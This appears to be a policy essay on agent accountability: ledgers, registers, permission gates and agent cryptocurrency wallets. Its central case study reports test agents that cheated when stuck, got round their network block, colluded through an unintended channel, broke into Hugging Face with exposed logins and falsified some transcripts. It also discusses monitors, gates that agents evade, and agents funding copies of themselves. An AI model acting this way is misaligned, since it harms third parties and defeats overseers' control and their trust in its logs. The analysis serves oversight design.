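Destroying a key is useful because it also makes forgotten backups unreadable. The firm would need a separate key for each record, or deleting one customer's details would erase the whole day's records. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 20,000 records take up only 640 kilobytes. But nobody can prove they have destroyed every copy of a key. The EDPB also warns that any encryption will become outdated if a blockchain keeps the data indefinitely. An attacker could copy an encrypted diagnosis from a public blockchain today and read it in 20 years, so the firm should keep even encrypted records on its own server.

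A type of cryptographic commitment avoids that danger. It resembles a salted hash, but every possible value, paired with its own secret number, fits the published number equally well. Once the firm deletes the data and its secret number, no amount of computing can recover the value. But someone with enough computing power could find a secret number that makes a false record fit, so this privacy protection weakens the evidence in the very long run.

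A permissioned blockchain can expose a company's trade secrets to the competitors that share it. If the seven timber bidders ran one together, each could see when the others bid and how often, even if it couldn't read the prices. The blockchain would hide these records only from the public, who aren't competing for the timber.

Zero-knowledge proofs are the most promising way to show compliance without opening the log, although the EDPB wants organisations to test them carefully and combine them with other safeguards. The firm should agree with the auditor in advance which statements it will prove, because the answers to unlimited questions could reveal the data. If an auditor could ask whether the sealed bid was above any figure, each answer would halve the range of possible bids, and 20 answers would reveal the bid to the euro. The firm also has to make each proof while it still has the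 data.

### What a hash proves after deletion

After the firm deletes the customer's details and the salt, the insurer can still use the root on the blockchain to check other records from that day. For the deleted details, the root shows only that something existed. The EDPB says an entry like this has "lost all its semantics" and serves only to check the entries around it.

Keeping records secret also stops outsiders from checking them. Someone who has only the root can't tell whether a day's payments were honest or fraudulent. Privacy therefore removes most of what a public blockchain offers the public. It still benefits people the firm shows its records to, but a few independent witnesses could protect them just as well. The EDPB would allow public blockchains only where public access is necessary for at least one purpose of the processing, which is hard to argue for a building firm's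 invoices.

A dishonest operator could also delete the record of an unapproved payment and claim that a customer had asked it to. Logging each deletion, with the reason and the name of whoever authorised it, would make this riskier. Brömme suggests software that regularly compares stored records with their anchored hashes and anchors its own reports. These reports could show that a record was intact the day before its deletion, but not what it contained. An auditor who had read the record could say what it contained, but outsiders would have to trust the auditor.

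Fixed retention periods make it harder to excuse keeping records too long or deleting them too soon. The firm could delete the diagnosis when the bathroom is finished but keep the amount and the approval until the time limit for legal claims has passed.

### Who should see what

| Who | What they need | What they usually don't need |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's owner | What the agent did and whom it told | An employee's private use of a company's agent |
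| The other party to a deal | The entries about that deal and proof of authority | Prices offered to others |
| An auditor | All approvals, totals and a sample of full records | Messages unrelated to the rules under review |
| A court | The entries that bear on the dispute | The rest of the log |
| Everyone | The published roots, and perhaps the operator's name | Individual actions |

Separate keys make these limits practical, because the firm can open five records for the timber company and leave the day's other 19,995 closed. But the firm would choose the five, and it could leave out an earlier attempt to use a stolen password without the timber company knowing. A court could let an independent expert search the whole log under a duty of confidentiality and disclose only the relevant records. The Council's October text takes a similar approach to data sharing. According to the Society for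 Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, nobody could disclose trade secrets to a country outside the EU until the holder and user of the data had taken all necessary confidentiality measures.

### Would a register of agents record what people do?

The fear that a permanent record would expose private information and trade secrets is well founded for ETHOS, which would keep an agent's decisions alongside its identity. Most other proposals separate the register of agents from the records of their actions. A register entry showing that a person has an agent reveals very little about that person.

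Checking the register could reveal far more. If every clinic and shop checked there whether her agent's mandate was still valid, the register could end up listing the same clinic, insurer and solicitor as her assistant's own log. At 200 actions a day, it would collect 73,000 entries about her in a year. Services can avoid this by downloading the full list of revoked mandates, as the timber supplier could with the chamber of commerce's credentials.

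Technical design can't settle how a state will use the register. A law could forbid the register to log queries, but a later parliament could require it to. The fear is therefore strongest for a compulsory register that covers every private assistant and answers queries online. It is much weaker for companies whose agents handle other people's money. The building firm already appears in a company register, and an entry for its invoice agent would reveal little more. A cancer clinic already asks for the patient's name, so it would learn almost nothing more from a state register that lists the assistant that made the call.

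## Would such a system reach the agents that do the most harm?

People who would willingly register an assistant and log its calls to a clinic are probably not the most worrying operators. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a harder test of the three demands. It is still a fairly easy one, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, a well-known company with detailed logs and security staff on call. Investigators would have much less to work with if the agents belonged to a criminal.

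### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in an environment without direct internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through a shared internal service, found logins that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and used them to break into Hugging Face's systems.

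The best count of the agents comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not intended them to have, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, while Hugging Face believes they wanted the solutions.

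| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the tests, and they decide the tests can continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart |
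| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and identify OpenAI's agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

It therefore took nine days from the first intrusion to find out who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI had even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some logins they had collected, and Hugging Face had already cancelled them in response to the attack.

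### Which records survived

Hugging Face's figure of about 17,600 actions comes from its technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Much of the evidence came from logs that the agents had left on a third party's machine, which Hugging Face was lucky to retrieve while fighting off the attack. Otherwise, it would have had mostly its own logs.

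The timeline refers to a single agent. METR could count about 700 because OpenAI gave it around 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR estimates that even these transcripts cover only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message channel, and it had to approximate when individual actions happened. It also found small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

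Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, although METR says the removals did not affect its main conclusions.

### Would a ledger have stopped the attack?

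Neither OpenAI nor METR tested the three demands, so the answers here are inferences from their accounts.

A ledger would probably have documented the attack better but not prevented or shortened it. OpenAI already had records and alerts, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. If OpenAI had published an hourly hash of its logs, its staff would have had the same information on 27 June and could have made the same decision.

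The benefit would have come afterwards, in checking whether the messages had been altered. METR's copy dates from 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the messages. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter them but can't rule it out. If an outside witness had collected hourly hashes of the messages, starting on 8 July, METR could have checked. The witness would have had to be somewhere the agents couldn't reach, but it wouldn't have needed a blockchain.

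MolTrust, whose writer builds evidence systems for agents and admits an interest, argues that signed and linked records would be better than the reconstruction Hugging Face had to make. Such records would have made the order of events easier to establish, but OpenAI would have held them, and Hugging Face didn't yet know whom to ask. Finding the owner took longer than reconstructing the actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI tools reduced that analysis from days to hours.

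### Would human permission have stopped it?

Of the three demands, permission had the best chance of preventing the attack, but OpenAI staff had already let the tests continue on 27 June, and the company had approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't realise at the time how significant the agents' messages to each other were. Another approval step would have helped only if the approvers had known about the messages.

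The block on internet access was also a kind of gate, and the agents got around it. A gate that examined every command before it ran would have been harder to avoid. OpenAI's automated reviewer does something similar for its commercial coding agents, but it wasn't part of these tests. Preliminary experiments after the attack indicated that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined. A permission rule would therefore have had to cover a company's internal tests as well as its products.

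The actions Hugging Face recovered came about 22 seconds apart on average. Two people on duty at all times could have kept up with them if each action took 30 seconds to review. But nobody knew in advance which agents would attack, so reviewers would have had to watch tens of thousands of agents. They would also have had to tell unauthorised break-ins from those the test required.

A gate that only refuses requests also lets a persistent agent keep trying. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands in the experiment with professional testers. If an agent made 20 attempts and each had the same independent chance of being blocked, the chance that at least one got through would be

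1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90%

Real attempts are not independent, because a check that blocks a command once will often block it again. But these agents varied their methods and shared what worked. After a few refusals, a gate should therefore suspend the agent until a person has investigated.

OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. It now summons staff at any hour for its most serious alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own claim, made with hindsight, and earlier alarms had not led it to stop the tests permanently.

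The agents sometimes asked each other for permission, rather than asking a person. One proposed to the group that it email the owner of a dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as outside the task. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what the others were doing, and none of them alerted anyone. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A gate therefore has to intercept actions itself rather than rely on agents to submit the difficult cases.

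### Would a named owner have made a difference?

A link to an accountable owner wouldn't have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, but it might have shortened the wider incident. Some of OpenAI's agents kept running after Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, and on 19 July agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. If Hugging Face had used such a link to call OpenAI on 13 July, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before the 19 July break-in.

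This assumes Hugging Face would have seen the link. The agents were using real people's logins, so a credential naming OpenAI would have helped only if the agents had also presented it. Hugging Face did find the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. A shared list of emergency contacts might therefore have been as useful as a register of agents, and much easier to set up.

Knowing the owner's name also doesn't guarantee consequences. Schneier asks why the authorities haven't charged OpenAI under the main US hacking law, and compares the attack with the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. A register wouldn't make it easier to prove intent.

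### Agents that would stay outside

OpenAI could have met all three demands if it had chosen to or if a law had required it. Other operators could ignore them.

The developer of an open-weight model has published the files needed to run it and can't take them back. Someone with suitable hardware can run the model privately and leave out the recorder, the gate and the credential. Hugging Face said in its 16 July announcement that it didn't know whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or a hosted one, even though it had recorded more than 17,000 events.

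Open-weight models also helped the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A rule requiring registration of every privately run agent before use could slow an emergency investigation unless defenders had registered their agents in advance.

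Criminals would either ignore the register or use somebody else's identity, as the fraudster who paid a student €200 did. An operator in another country might register truthfully and still be out of reach if that country's courts and police refused to help. Schneier says that if a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face, it would have been an international crisis. A reliable record would help a government decide whom to blame, but it couldn't make a foreign government stop the agents.

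The most common unregistered agents may be harmless ones that use their owner's login, like the Estonian e-resident's assistant. Their owners mostly want to save time. A bank can't identify these agents, but it can limit the damage from a mistake or a hijacking by requiring the owner to confirm large payments on a separate device.

The people most determined to cause harm would therefore be the least affected by registration. This is a strong objection to any claim that a register would stop criminals, but a weaker one to regulating known companies, because the July attack came from one of them. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. This could achieve much of what an accountability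 ledger is meant to do, without registering every agent.

### Could banks, websites and cloud providers refuse them?

Advocates can reply that an unregistered agent still needs services from other companies. If banks, payment networks, cloud providers and websites all refused it, its operator would have to register it or accept that it could do very little.

| Who refuses | What the agent loses | How it might get round this | Who else might lose access |
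|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and payment networks | Ordinary payments | A lent account, or cryptocurrency | People and small firms that can't pass the identity checks |
| Cloud providers | Rented computers | Private hardware, or a hijacked customer account | Students and small developers, especially abroad |
| Websites | Data and accounts | A person's login | People mistaken for agents, and researchers who collect web pages |

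The July attack gives a little evidence about what happens when a service refuses agents. Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. METR found that they then looked for ways around the rejection. OpenAI told METR that it hadn't seen any agent create a new account, so Hugging Face's checks on new users may have worked, but the agents got in with existing users' logins.

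The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and worked through it. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The customer was legitimate and would have passed an identity check. Cloud providers could notice unusual activity and cut it off, but they would have to monitor what customers' machines do, and a register wouldn't provide that monitoring.

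A website can refuse unregistered agents only if it can recognise them. Suppose a site has a million visits a day, and 10,000 are from unregistered agents. If its software detects 90% of those agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other visitors, it will refuse 9,000 agents and 9,900 legitimate visitors. The site could ask flagged visitors to prove they are human, but an agent whose owner is nearby could ask the owner to do it.

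Refusal also has to be widespread. If an agent needs just one of 20 cloud providers, and each has an independent 95% chance of enforcing the rule, the chance that all 20 do so is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The agent would probably find a provider that accepts it. It may not need one, since a commenter on Hugging Face's announcement says GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", probably meaning Nvidia's small desktop computers. Banks are in a stronger position because they already check their customers' identities and can hold a suspicious payment. A payment is also easier to define than a visit from an agent.

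Services must also make their logins hard to copy. Anyone who found one of the exposed Hugging Face logins could use it. If uploading a file had also required a signature from a key on the user's device, a copied login would not have been enough. This might not have prevented the whole attack, because the agents exploited other weaknesses too, but it would have protected the service against both unregistered agents and human thieves.

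Finally, checks cost money, and a shop that turns away an honest customer's unregistered assistant loses a sale, while much of the benefit goes to other companies. Shops may not take part unless the law requires them to or makes them liable for the harm that unregistered agents cause. Senator Warner's bill would encourage platforms to use registration, but it would apply mainly in the United States.

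A universal rule could give the largest platforms too much power. A shopping site could reject a rival's assistant and call it a safety measure. A developer in a country without a recognised issuer of credentials might have no way to qualify. People who depend on an assistant because of a disability could lose access to services that other customers still use directly. An appeals process would help, but a person trying to renew a prescription might not be able to wait for a decision.

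A narrower rule would do less damage. A website could let any agent read public pages but require an accountable owner before an agent uploads software or places an order on credit. A bank could let an agent view a balance with an ordinary login but require it to be registered before it sends money to a new account. Unregistered agents could still do a lot, but services would concentrate their checks on the actions that do the most harm when they go wrong.

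### Money that nobody can freeze

Banks that refuse unregistered agents might also drive them towards cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that the unusual properties of these tools could give agents new ways to cause harm.

Anyone can open a blockchain address without giving a name, and with a currency such as ether, no bank can freeze the money in it. A smart contract keeps working as long as its blockchain does, unless its author included a way to stop it. Some of these properties attract advocates of blockchain records because they prevent an operator from secretly rewriting a log, but they can also prevent a court from reversing a payment.

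A hijacked agent with $5,000 could rent a server at $20 a day and run a copy of itself for 250 days. If the money were in the building firm's bank account, the firm could call the bank and stop the payments. If it were at a blockchain address and only the agent had the key, the firm would have to find the server and persuade its owner to switch it off. An agent could also put money into a smart contract that pays strangers for stolen data, and the offer would remain open after the agent was shut down.

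The position paper argues that the danger deserves attention but doesn't measure how likely it is. The small volume of payments through x402 suggests that few agents handle much cryptocurrency so far. According to OpenAI and METR, the July attackers used exposed logins and other people's machines, so agents can do serious harm without any money. But the Bybit theft shows how much thieves can take once they control a wallet, even though anyone can watch the transfers on a public blockchain.

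Marino and Juels call for more technical research into preventing and limiting these harms, to make it safer to give agents access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts. Spending limits and token freezes give partial protection, but a limit on the owner's account doesn't apply to money the agent earns or steals elsewhere. A developer can give a contract an expiry date or a stop button, but a malicious agent that writes its own contract has no reason to include either.

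### Does the ledger need agents with wallets?

An oversight ledger doesn't require agents to hold assets. The building firm's log server can publish each root from the firm's own address, so the agent never needs the key. At the November 2026 prices, $10 of ether would pay for hourly anchors for about six weeks, so a thief who took over the server could steal very little. If the firm used a group of outside witnesses instead, it wouldn't need cryptocurrency.

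The other two demands, human permission and an accountable owner, don't require a blockchain either. A manager can approve a bank transfer with a signature from a phone, and a chamber of commerce can issue a credential without a token. If a regulator wanted a deposit to cover possible harm, the accountable company could pay it into an ordinary bank account, where a court could reach it.

Agents need wallets only if they pay in cryptocurrency as part of their work, or if the design relies on smart contracts to control their spending. The second reason is partly circular, because the contract mainly protects money that the operator itself moved onto the blockchain. A company might still have good reasons to pay this way, such as needing to make very small payments to suppliers in many countries. It should weigh those reasons separately from the case for keeping a trustworthy record, particularly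 when the same vendor is selling both the payment system and the record.
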